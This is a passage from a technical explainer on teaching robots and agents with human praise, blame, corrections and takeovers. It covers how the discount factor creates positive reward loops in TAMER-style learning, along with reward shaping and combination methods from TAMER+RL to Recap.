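which is more for longer trips, so generosity rewards dawdling. The far-sighted coach's advantages show how little it takes. They were 0 for every step of the detour and negative for everything else, so a robot could add them up with any γ and still finish. If the coach adds slightly more than 1 to each of them, a robot with γ = 0.9 earns more by standing at the wall forever. A robot with γ = 0 is unaffected, because the verdicts keep their order.

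### How far ahead earlier systems looked

In 2012, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, pointed out that every earlier system had discounted human reward more steeply than designers usually discount a built-in one. Nobody had remarked on this before, and some of the figures were unpublished, so Knox and Stone had to get them from the researchers by email. TAMER, with its γ of 0, was the extreme case. These were the others:

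| Learner | Task | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot | episodic | 0.75 |
| Robot trained by voice | episodic | 0.9 |
| Agent in a text-based online community | continuing | 0.7 |
| Robot in a study of human guidance | continuing | 0.75 |
| Robot taught by imitation and feedback | continuing | 0.9 |
| Controller for a prosthesis | continuing | 0.99 |

The prosthesis controller looks like an exception because its steps last only 5 milliseconds. The same rate of discounting would correspond to a γ of about 0.2 over the 0.8-second steps in Knox and Stone's own experiments.

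Knox and Stone suspected that positive circuits explained the pattern. Coaches tend to praise more than they blame, and the data from earlier TAMER sessions were even more lopsided than Sophie's. Of 46 coaches, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 were teaching Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines in a game. Designers of artificial rewards already knew that an extra reward could trap an agent in a loop, and they had found a form of reward shaping that cannot cause this. But nobody had connected the problem with human coaches.

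### Tasks that end at the goal

Knox and Stone's first test used mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Like the robot at the wall, the car has to move away from its goal for a while. Knox and Stone took the models of human reward that TAMER had learned from 19 coaches in an earlier study and used each as the reward function for a reinforcement learning agent, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 trips of up to 400 steps each.

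At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result over the last 500 trips, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since with every model the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per trip than the agent at γ = 0. All five agents that Knox and Stone watched were driving in circles. Many agents had driven well at first and got worse as they learned more. However, the coaches had given their feedback to an agent with γ = 0, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

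In the second experiment, each coach therefore trained an agent with the discount factor under test. Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Coaches first steered the frog themselves and had a practice session. They then trained it with one key for +1 and another for −1, and could press a key repeatedly to send a stronger signal. A session ended after the frog had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each coach a frog with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After exclusions, 42 coaches remained.

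The frog ran an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. It combines TAMER's model of human reward, Ĥ(s, a), with value iteration, a textbook method for planning with a known map. For every square s, the program repeats the update

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the square to which a leads. It swept through the whole maze about 40 times per move, so the values caught up with a new verdict within a few moves. The frog then took the action with the largest sum. At γ = 0 the second term vanishes and VI-TAMER behaves like TAMER. Because the frog came close to maximising whatever it was set to maximise, Knox and Stone could attribute failures to the objective and rule out slow learning.

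Performance fell steadily as γ rose. The significance tests in the paper imply that all 10 frogs reached the water five times at γ = 0, compared with 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the drops at 0.9 and 1 are statistically significant.

The balance of praise and blame fits the explanation. At every discount factor, the frogs that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any that did. If people criticised bad learners more, the unsuccessful frogs would have had the lower ratio. All ten coaches at γ = 0 gave mostly praise, while most coaches at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly blame. Some coaches had evidently adapted, including one at γ = 0.9 who reported that the frog barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

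Knox and Stone also searched each coach's reward model for loops with a positive total reward. Any such loop would keep a frog with γ = 1 from the water forever. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. (Summaries in their later papers give other percentages, but both detailed accounts give this count.) Half of the coaches who gave more blame than praise overall had still created such a loop by giving too little blame within it. The seven models without such loops all came from coaches whose praise added up to less than 0.63 times their blame.

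### Removing the ending

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the frog reached the water, its program treated the return to the start as an ordinary move, so the task never ended and the value of reaching the goal included the value of starting again. Coaches saw the same maze and got the same instructions. After exclusions, 107 coaches remained, with 20 to 23 at each discount factor.

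This time, success hardly depended on γ as long as it was below 1. The frog reached the water five times for 19 of 23 coaches at γ = 0.99, 14 of 20 at 0.9, and 12 of 23 at 1. Researchers normally avoid γ = 1 in continuing tasks because the totals become infinite. Praise was also no longer linked to failure. At γ = 0.9 and below, the more successful frogs had received proportionally more praise. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from live human reward.

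Knox and Stone ran the episodic and continuing experiments at different times with different people, so the comparison between them is not randomised. A later experiment that ran both versions side by side had the same result. It also added a black pit, closer to the start than the water was, that sent the frog back to the start. With VI-TAMER at γ = 0.99, far more coaches got the frog to the water ten times in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001).

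The pit also prevented a coach from succeeding by punishing everything. That approach can work in the episodic maze without a pit, because a frog that loses reward on every move does best by ending the task as soon as possible. With a pit nearby, the frog can end the task soonest by jumping in.

Since success no longer depended on γ, a designer could just as well have kept it at 0, which is simpler. Knox and Stone therefore tested whether far-sighted frogs had learned more than a route. When a coach praises every correct move, a frog with γ = 0 learns what to do on the squares where it was praised. A frog with γ = 0.99 can also learn that the area around the water is valuable and use its map to work out another way there.

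In the first test, the frogs that had reached the water five times in training started from each of ten squares off the shortest route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 frogs found the water from all ten squares, and frogs with lower discount factors did so less often. Experience may explain part of this advantage, because frogs with different discount factors may have differed in how often they visited those squares during training.

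The second test blocked the shortest route two squares before the water and gave each frog 100 moves to reach it. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 frogs succeeded, against 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1. None succeeded with γ below 0.9. This is the programme's best evidence for letting a robot look ahead for itself, although more than half of the frogs at γ = 0.99 failed.

### When the robot updates only nearby places

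VI-TAMER can sweep through every square because there are only 30. A robot with a camera and an arm has far too many states for that, so most practical algorithms focus their computation on states close to the current one. Knox and Stone imitated this with a version called aVI-TAMER, which simulates paths of 40 moves from the frog's current square and updates only the squares on those paths.

In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER frogs (22 coaches) needed a median of 70 moves to first reach the water, and aVI-TAMER frogs (19 coaches) needed 250. The aVI-TAMER frogs also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap, because four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of the search by less than one move.

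They suspect praise is again the cause. Every value starts at 0, and because most human reward is positive, squares that receive updates soon have higher values than the rest. The frog therefore stays where it has already been, and those squares receive still more updates. Maps of the frogs' values support this account, as many distant squares were still at 0.

The same thing can happen at the wall. Suppose the coach has praised only the step from S0 to S1, and everything else has a value of 0. At S1, going on has a value of 0, while turning back lets the robot earn the praise again, so a robot with any γ above 0 turns back. One full-strength −1 for turning back corrects this, but the coach may have to repeat the correction at each new place. Full sweeps probably help because TAMER's model generalises a little. If praise near the start raises the predicted reward in unexplored squares to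 0.05 per move, a full sweep at γ = 0.99 gives those squares a value of about 5, whereas a local search may never reach them.

Making the task continuing no longer clearly improved overall performance. Frogs in the continuing version seemed less likely to unlearn a perfect route. About 37% of 11 frogs relapsed, compared with 78% of 9 in the episodic version, but with so few frogs this could be chance. In mountain car, where Knox and Stone reran the 19 old reward models with a locally updating algorithm, the continuing version was better at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

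In the episodic version of the maze with the pit, aVI-TAMER succeeded more often than VI-TAMER, even though VI-TAMER was better at maximising human reward. Knox and Stone suggest that aVI-TAMER, as the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. A better planner can make the robot worse at its task if the sum of a coach's praise is the wrong thing to maximise.

Setting all initial values high would encourage a robot to explore, but Knox and Stone see two difficulties. The robot would try almost everything, including actions the coach had just criticised, and so would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes every time the coach gives feedback. Resetting the values after each change would erase what the robot had learned, while the effect of setting them high only once would soon fade. In their longer article, they suggest that setting the values only slightly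 high might still work. They recommend a low γ for current applications and leave far-sighted learning from human reward to further research.

### Later work

Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, tried to solve the problem of local updates by having the coach first steer the robot to the goal once. Their maze also had 30 squares and a shortest route of 19 moves, with the goal next to the start but behind a wall. Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, supplied TAMER's initial reward model, so the squares along the route had useful values before the coach had judged any action on them. The coach then refined the model with praise and blame.

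At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, robots with a demonstration learned the best route in three or four trips, compared with five to eight without one. At 0 and 0.7, the demonstration saved only about one trip. Robots with a demonstration also needed fewer moves in total as the discount factor rose and they gave more weight to future rewards.

The evidence is thin, however. One of the researchers did all the coaching, with ten trials per setting. In the trials without a demonstration, 75% to 82% of the feedback was negative. A researcher who gives mostly negative feedback is much less likely than a member of the public to create positive circuits. Li and colleagues did not test how well the robot would have done with the demonstration alone.

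Other researchers have asked whether people intend their praise to be added up at all. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two accounts of what a teacher expects, either that the learner will try to collect as much reward as possible or that it will take each reward or punishment as a comment on the action. People trained a virtual animal by judging isolated actions in the first experiment and by teaching it over time in the second. Both experiments favoured the second account. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later reached the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

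This would explain why coaches' rewards create loops that a robot can repeat to collect more reward. A coach who gives +1 for a step forward and nothing for a step back has judged each step sensibly, and has no reason to check their sum.

No replication of the discounting experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, a pilot study in which 14 people judged recordings of a physical robot arm picking up a toy and putting it down. Half of the recordings showed failures, but people still gave more praise than blame. The average ratio of praise to blame was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plainer one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The study confirms the tendency to praise, but it did not vary γ, and the arm did not learn from the feedback.

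The same paper proposes a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into blame when a coach keeps praising actions that the built-in reward marks as poor. It does so more often if the coach continues. In a small test on a simulated grid, with praise making up two thirds of the feedback, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18 in ten trips. The modified version did better but never scored above 0. The method is hard to apply to a robot that has only its coach to learn from, because the program needs a built-in reward to detect undeserved praise.

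## Adding a coach to a reward the robot already has

Many robots have a built-in reward. Their designers have good reason to keep it, because it runs continuously and may register things that a tired coach would miss, such as a light collision. If the reward is short-sighted, though, the coach has to give feedback that outweighs it or change the reward itself.

### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose the robot at the wall has γ = 0 and still receives the built-in reward, and the coach adds a bonus for going on. At S0, going on earns −1 and staying earns 0, so the bonus has to be more than 1. At S1, going on earns −1 and turning back earns +1, so the bonus has to be more than 2. At S2, both actions earn +1, so any bonus breaks the tie, and from S3 the robot needs no bonus.

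Blaming the wrong action works as well as praising the right one, because the robot only compares totals. But a coach with one key for +1 and another for −1 cannot reliably get the robot past S1. Praise raises the total for going on to 0 and blame lowers the total for turning back to 0, so the two actions tie. When the robot learned from the coach alone, it needed only the order of the coach's verdicts, but now the coach also has to know the scale of a reward that somebody else wrote.

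The coach also has to keep giving the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 1.5 at S0, 2.5 at S1 and 0.5 at S2. The robot's estimate for leaving the wall settles at 0.5, against 0 for staying. The coach then stops giving bonuses, and the robot keeps learning, moving each estimate a fifth of the way towards what it receives. The first departure without the bonus lowers the estimate for leaving to 0.2, and the second lowers it to −0.04. After that the robot stays at the wall, because it had learned the value of the bonus but nothing about the far side.

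A higher γ causes a different problem. With γ = 0.9, the robot would complete the detour without a coach. If a coach still gives the same three bonuses, they create a positive circuit between S1 and S2, and going back and forth is worth 12.6, compared with 10.95 for finishing from S1.

### Rewriting the reward function

Hirokawa and Suzuki's Coaching method stores the coach's judgement in the reward function, where it can remain after the praise ends. The fullest account is Hirokawa's (廣川, 2014) doctoral thesis, *人間機械系の相互作用特性の理解に基づく行動学習支援に関する研究*.

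When the coach says "good" or "bad", the program first looks for what the coach meant among the states the robot passed through in a fixed window shortly before the signal. To set the window, Hirokawa timed four men in their twenties, who all responded within a second of seeing the relevant movement.

The program then changes the reward. In the version for continuous movement, the reward in state x is

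r(x) = r_init(x) + Σ w_k b_k(x)

where r_init is the original built-in reward, each b_k is a smooth bump centred on one point of the state space, and the weights w_k, which the coach controls, set the heights of the bumps. After "good", the program works backwards through the states in the window, from the latest, x_n, to the earliest. For each one it computes

δ_k = λⁿ⁻ᵏR + γr(x_k) − r(x_{k−1})

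and raises the weights of the nearby bumps in proportion to δ_k. R is the size of the praise, and λ shrinks it for earlier states. The result is a slope that rises towards the state the coach liked.

"Bad" sets the weights of all bumps near the criticised states to 0 rather than creating a penalty. It does the same in the robot's value function and in its rule for choosing actions, so around those states the robot forgets what it has learned and moves at random again. A coach who has praised the wrong thing can therefore use "bad" to undo the praise.

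At the wall, a slope of this kind would be enough to make the robot take the detour even with γ = 0, because the rewritten reward is attached to places and the robot collects it on arrival. If the coach's part of the reward is 0 at S0, 1.5 at S1, 3 at S2 and 4.5 at S3, each step of the detour earns more than its alternative. The coach's additions stay in the reward after the coach leaves, so the robot keeps making the detour.

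In a simpler version for tasks with a finite list of states, the program fits a probability distribution to the states in the window. The coach's reward for a state is the lowest value that the last few distributions give it. A single mistaken signal therefore has little effect, because the other distributions give the states in its window a low value. Each distribution also fades by a factor of e^(−τ/T) after τ seconds, where T sets the speed, so a robot with γ = 0 eventually goes back to the wall if the coach stops giving signals.

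Hirokawa tested both versions on an arm with six joints and a pendulum hanging from its end. The program controlled one joint and observed only the pendulum's angle and speed. It had to swing the pendulum up to within 5 degrees of upright and keep it there. The arm has to build momentum by swinging the pendulum back and forth, so it must sometimes move away from the goal, as at the wall. In simulation, an uncoached learner rewarded only near the top had not managed the task after 100 attempts. To coach the physical arm, a person watched it on a screen with a camera behind it and drew a circle or a cross over the arm's image with a pen.

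With the finite list of states, reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, while the coached learner succeeded in simulation and on the physical arm. Maps of the simulated reward after 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 attempts show the rewarded region moving from the hanging position towards the upright one as the coach raised the standard.

With continuous movement, three people each coached a simulated arm for 100 attempts of 30 seconds. Two greatly improved the results, but the third kept praising vigorous upward swings, and the pendulum learned to keep spinning instead of stopping at the top. That looks like a positive circuit, since every turn passes through the praised states again. Grüneberg and Suzuki blamed one coach's failure in simulation on too much negative feedback, so the two accounts either concern different coaches or give different causes for the same failure.

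The physical arm also learned better with a coach over 20 attempts. But the graph of time spent upright goes up to only one second, compared with 20 seconds for the simulation, so the arm appears to have swung the pendulum up without holding it there for long. The thesis does not state how many people coached the arm.

Hirokawa designed the method for tasks in which the robot can move smoothly from start to goal, and did not intend it to be applied directly to tasks with required stops along the way. In the thesis, Hirokawa suggests splitting those tasks and coaching each part separately.

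### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

An extra reward can ruin a task that the robot would have learned alone, as the bonuses at γ = 0.9 did. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the built-in reward whenever the robot moves from s to s′. The robot gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and has to pay when it leaves.

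To see why this is safe, add up F over a trip. Each potential enters once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With the discounting, these cancel exactly. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof: after T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The second depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, the first term could favour one ending over another, so *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of 0 wherever a task ends.

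The best values at the wall for γ = 0.9 make a good potential. They are 6.2, 8, 10, 10 and 10 for S0 to S4, with 0 for the finish:

| Robot is at | F for going on | F for the alternative | Built-in reward plus F, going on | Built-in reward plus F, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (the wall) | 1 | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| S1 | 1 | −2.42 | 0 | −1.42 |
| S2 | −1 | −2.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| S3 | −1 | | 0 | |
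| S4 | −10 | | 0 | |

The last two columns are the advantages that the far-sighted coach reported earlier. This is because, if Φ is the best value function, the built-in reward plus F equals R + γV(s′) − V(s), which is by definition the advantage under the best policy. A robot that compares only the immediate totals therefore chooses correctly. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) argues that earlier work had undervalued this benefit, and treats it as the ideal solution to the problem of which action deserves credit.

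In the table, going from S1 to S2 earns an extra 1, and turning back loses 2.8, or 2.52 after discounting, so the round trip loses 1.52. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that a loop of n steps from s changes the return by −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which is −0.19 × 8 here. If the robot repeats the loop forever, its total from shaping is −8, the same as if it had finished. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that single steps inside a loop can still add reward, but the robot always loses that gain over the rest of the loop.

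The guarantee holds when F uses the same γ as the robot. At γ = 0, F is just −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the short-sighted robot stays at the wall. To get it to move away, the designer has to compute F with the coach's γ of 0.9 and add it to the reward of a robot with γ = 0. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the robot's behavior depends entirely on the quality of the potential.

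The potential can still be fairly rough. The robot makes the whole detour if Φ rises by more than 1.11 from S0 to S1 and by more than 2.22 from S0 to S2, and is higher at S3 than at S1. Potentials of 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 would work. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal would not, because it falls as the robot leaves the wall. A robot with γ = 0.9 would eventually overcome such a mistake, since shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it might learn more slowly. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial value estimates, so experience can correct the coach's potential.

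The coach's silence matters little while F remains in the program, because the program computes F without anyone present. If the designer removes F, a robot with γ = 0 goes back to the wall once it relearns from the built-in reward. A far-sighted robot, by contrast, has learned to rank actions correctly, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping can compensate for an agent's short-sightedness, but not for a reward that omits the later payoff. Without the +10 at the end, the detour is not worth taking at any γ below 1, and this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A coach who still wants the robot to take the detour has to change the optimal policy.

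Spontaneous praise rarely has the required form anyway, because coaches seldom take it back when the robot turns round. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a designer can't guarantee that any other extra reward for moving between states will preserve the best policy. Later researchers tried to allow advice about actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes how Wiewiora and colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, which requires the robot to add the potential back when it chooses an action. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues developed a way in 2015 to convert any extra reward into a potential that changes over time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Their own method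 reduces the extra reward to nothing by the end of training. That protects a good built-in reward from a bad coach, but the robot with γ = 0 would return to the wall once the extra reward was gone.

### Influencing the choice of action

A coach can also leave the reward alone and influence the robot's choices directly. Knox and Stone, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used a model of the coach's feedback, learned by TAMER, to help an agent that afterwards learned from a built-in reward. They call the combination TAMER+RL. In one variant, action biasing, the robot takes the action with the highest

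Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

where Q comes from the built-in reward, Ĥ is the predicted human reward and β sets the coach's influence. In another, control sharing, the robot takes the coach's favourite action with probability β and otherwise chooses for itself. These two stood out in Knox and Stone's later comparison of combination techniques, which consistently found that it was better to influence the choice than to alter the learning update.

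At γ = 0, the arithmetic is the same for action biasing as for a bonus. If Ĥ is +1 for going on and −1 for the alternative, β has to be more than 1 to get the robot past S1. At γ = 0.9 the two methods differ, because with action biasing the robot never adds up Ĥ over time, so praise cannot inflate its value estimates and create a positive circuit. The bias takes the robot round the wall, it collects the 10, and its own estimate for leaving rises towards 6.2, by which point it no longer needs the coach.

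Knox and Stone also built a version in which a coach can step in at any time while the robot learns from the built-in reward. The coach's influence grows in situations where they have recently given feedback and slowly declines elsewhere. If the coach is wrong and then falls silent, the built-in reward gradually takes over again. This safeguard helps a far-sighted robot, but a robot with γ = 0 goes back to the wall again once the coach's influence fades.

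Policy shaping, a method from 2013, treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. Let C be the probability that any one verdict is correct, and let Δ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action. The probability that the action is right is then

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a coach is right 80% of the time and an action has two net approvals, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Two approvals in a row are 16 times as likely for a right action as for a wrong one.

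The robot multiplies this probability by the one from its own learning and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it uses a common rule that converts its own estimates at the wall, −1 for leaving and 0 for staying, into a 27% chance of leaving. If only one of the two actions can be right, two net approvals for leaving raise that chance to 85%. At S1, where the detour scores worse under the built-in reward, two approvals raise the chance of taking it from 12% to 68%. If the robot's own learning gives an action zero probability, approval can't raise it, because any probability times zero is zero.

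The calculation assumes that the coach's mistakes are independent, like those of someone who occasionally presses the wrong key. A coach who misunderstands the task makes the same mistake every time. After two wrong approvals, the program gives the wrong action a 94% probability of being right, and more feedback makes the error worse. If the coach has never given a verdict, Δ is 0 and P is 50%, which doesn't influence a choice between two actions. If the coach has approved the detour, the count remains, so even a robot with γ = 0 keeps its 85% chance of leaving.

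### Corrections alongside an imperfect reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines a coach's corrections with a proxy reward, the paper's term for a built-in reward that only approximates what the designer wants. Its method, ICoPro, shows the coach short recordings of the agent's behaviour. The coach may pick a moment and name a better action, or give no feedback if everything looks good. The program first adjusts its action values to fit the corrections, then learns from the corrections and the proxy reward together before collecting new behaviour.

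For each correction a*, the program tries to reduce the margin loss

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where l(a) is 0 for a* and a fixed margin m for every other action. The loss reaches 0 only when the corrected action beats all others by at least m. The usual reinforcement learning losses meanwhile pull the values towards the proxy reward. A simple calculation at the wall shows how this conflict ends for γ = 0. With one squared-error term per action and a weight of w on the margin loss, leaving the wall ends up ahead of staying by w − 1, and at S1 going on ends up ahead of turning back by w − 2, up to the margin m. The weight has to be more than 1 at S0 and more than 2 at S1, just like the bonus.

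Jiang and colleagues mostly used simulated coaches, who corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. In Atari games, the proxy reward was the sign of the game's own reward. These are average scores with the larger budget of corrections:

| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro | Simulated coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |
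| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

The simulated coaches had learned from the same signed rewards, so these scores show that corrections speed up learning, but not that they repair a wrong reward. A simulated motorway is a better test of repair, because the agent there learned from several proxy rewards, some with important parts missing. It reliably reached its coach's level with 1,500 corrections, but without them its results were unstable and it often settled for a poor policy.

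ICoPro also still performed well when random actions replaced up to a quarter of the coach's corrections. When half were random, the agent could do clearly better than its coach. The proxy reward helps here because random mistakes do not all push the agent toward the same behavior.

With 500 corrections from real people, ICoPro scored 7.83 in Pong, compared with −11.26 for a program that only imitated the same corrections. In motorway driving, with a proxy reward that only penalised crashes, the agent learned to overtake at high speed, which it never did from that reward alone. It still crashed in 22% of its drives, compared with 41% for the imitation program.

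The method keeps old corrections in memory, and they continue to shape the values. In states without a correction, it treats the robot's current best action as if the coach had recommended it. This makes learning more stable and saves the coach work, but it also means that silence counts as mild approval. If the coach never comments on S0, a robot with γ = 0 learns to stay there because the method reinforces the choice it already prefers.

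### Live ratings added to the task reward

GUIDE takes the most direct route and adds the coach's rating to the built-in reward at every step:

r = r_human + r_task

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the coach moves a mouse pointer over a scale while watching, so the ratings vary continuously. The program shifts each rating back by one or two seconds, depending on the game, to allow for reaction time. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the coach leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes.

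Fifty adults without training in the method coached agents in three simulated games. In bowling, GUIDE was only slightly better than the same learning algorithm without a coach. In the other two games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent in a maze, Zhang and colleagues report success rates up to 30% higher, and GUIDE needed about half the training time to match the uncoached agent. It also beat an updated version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points on average across all coaches. The agents explored the treasure maze faster after only two minutes of feedback, which may explain much of the gain, since the task reward doesn't indicate the right direction until the agent finds the treasure.

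GUIDE adds up human reward with γ at 0.99 on tasks that end at the goal, the conditions that produced positive circuits in the frog's maze. The task reward probably helped prevent them. Both maze games gave the agent −1 for every step and +10 for success, so wandering could only increase its total reward if the coach's ratings averaged more than +1 a step. A 15-second limit on each attempt also kept any loop short.

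Because the network keeps predicting the coach's bonus after the coach leaves, a robot with γ = 0 would still receive that bonus at the wall and keep making the detour. But the network also reproduces the coach's mistakes when the coach is no longer there to notice them. The standards it learned from the coach also stay fixed, while people tend to raise theirs as a learner improves. Coaching skill made a difference too. The 15 people with the best scores in tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning trained better agents than the group as a whole.

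### Takeovers as a penalty

A person who takes over the controls also passes judgement on what the robot was doing just before. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, turn that judgement into a reward. Their robot starts with a policy learned from 20 demonstrations, which stays fixed, and learns small corrections to it. When a person takes over, the program lowers the reward for the last few steps before the takeover:

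new reward = old reward − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2

where i = 0 is the step immediately before the takeover. With their settings of λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, the three penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The robot acts seven times a second, so together they cover less than half a second.

These amounts are deliberately tiny next to the built-in reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, which limits the total penalty to about 0.2, so a coach who steps in without good reason does little damage. But this also leaves the penalty too small to overcome a strong short-sighted reward. At the wall, it would lower the value of staying by 0.05, but a robot with γ = 0 needs a change of more than 1. The built-in reward in these experiments had the opposite fault of arriving only at the end of an attempt, so the robot could learn from even a small penalty which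 half-second had gone wrong.

The experiments used a physical UR5 arm, with three training runs per task. In the longest task, the arm had to guide a cable round a post and plug it in. With a side camera, the original policy succeeded 70% of the time, and after 45 minutes of training with takeovers the arm succeeded every time. Without that camera, the success rate rose from 46% to 88%. HIL-SERL, a leading method that learns the whole policy with human help, never completed the cable task with the same training time, although it nearly matched Res-HIL on the harder of two peg-in-hole tasks.

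To find out how much the penalty contributed, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed it in the easier peg task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular takeovers. When they kept the penalty but stopped the robot from imitating what people did during demonstrations and takeovers, it reached only 20%.

Res-HIL treats a lack of intervention as a sign that the robot is doing well enough. As the robot improves, people take over less often, and the penalties on the steps before a takeover disappear. This does no harm because the remaining reward is given only for finishing the task. But the program cannot distinguish a satisfied coach from one who has looked away, so it applies no penalty in either case.

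## Corrections and takeovers in long tasks on today's robots

Most of the robot arms that researchers coached in 2025 and 2026 receive a sparse reward, which depends only on whether an attempt succeeds, sometimes with a small penalty for every step. A sparse reward is not short-sighted, because it penalizes moving away from the goal no more than any other move, but it gives no information about which move to make next. The coach therefore guides the robot to its first successes and shows it how to recover when an attempt goes wrong, rather than having to outweigh a misleading reward.

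If the robot at the wall earns a reward only at the goal, it will head there if it is far-sighted and knows the way. But if it has never reached the goal, it has recorded only rewards of zero and has no reason to prefer one move to another. It may still reach a goal five moves away by luck. A task that takes a robot arm 200 seconds at 50 commands a second has 10,000 steps, and the arm is very unlikely to complete it by chance.

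### How Recap works

Recap is a training method from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to teach a pair of six-jointed arms to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The program gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. It does not discount rewards (γ = 1). If success is certain, the value of a situation is minus the number of steps left. At the wall, S0 would have a value of −5, S1 −4, and so on to −1 at S4. Each step of the detour has a reward of −1 but raises the value by 1 because the goal is one step nearer, so its advantage is 0.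 Turning back at S1 also has a reward of −1, and it lowers the value by 1 because the remaining route is one step longer, so its advantage is −2.

Amin and colleagues first train a value function on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, which cover many tasks and several types of robot. The value function predicts the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. It gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, on a scale that they adjust to the length of each task. They then train the policy on the same demonstrations, with an extra line of text that marks the advantage of each stretch of movement as positive or negative. They set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive.

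People supply more demonstrations for each new task. The program marks them all as positive, so this stage is ordinary imitation. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains why imitation is not enough. A robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place ends up in a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. The errors compound until the attempt fails.

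The robot therefore practises, making some attempts alone and others while an expert operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Unlike demonstrations, these takeovers start from situations caused by the robot's own mistakes.

After a round of practice, Amin and colleagues refit the value function to all the data for the task. They start each time from the pre-trained version, because they found that this prevents drift over several rounds. The program then computes the advantage of each of the robot's own actions as

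A = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

and marks the action as positive if A is above a threshold. At 50 commands a second, the calculation compares the robot's prospects now with its prospects one second later. The threshold usually lets about 40% of the practice data count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues let only about 10% pass, because the robot already folded them reliably but slowly.

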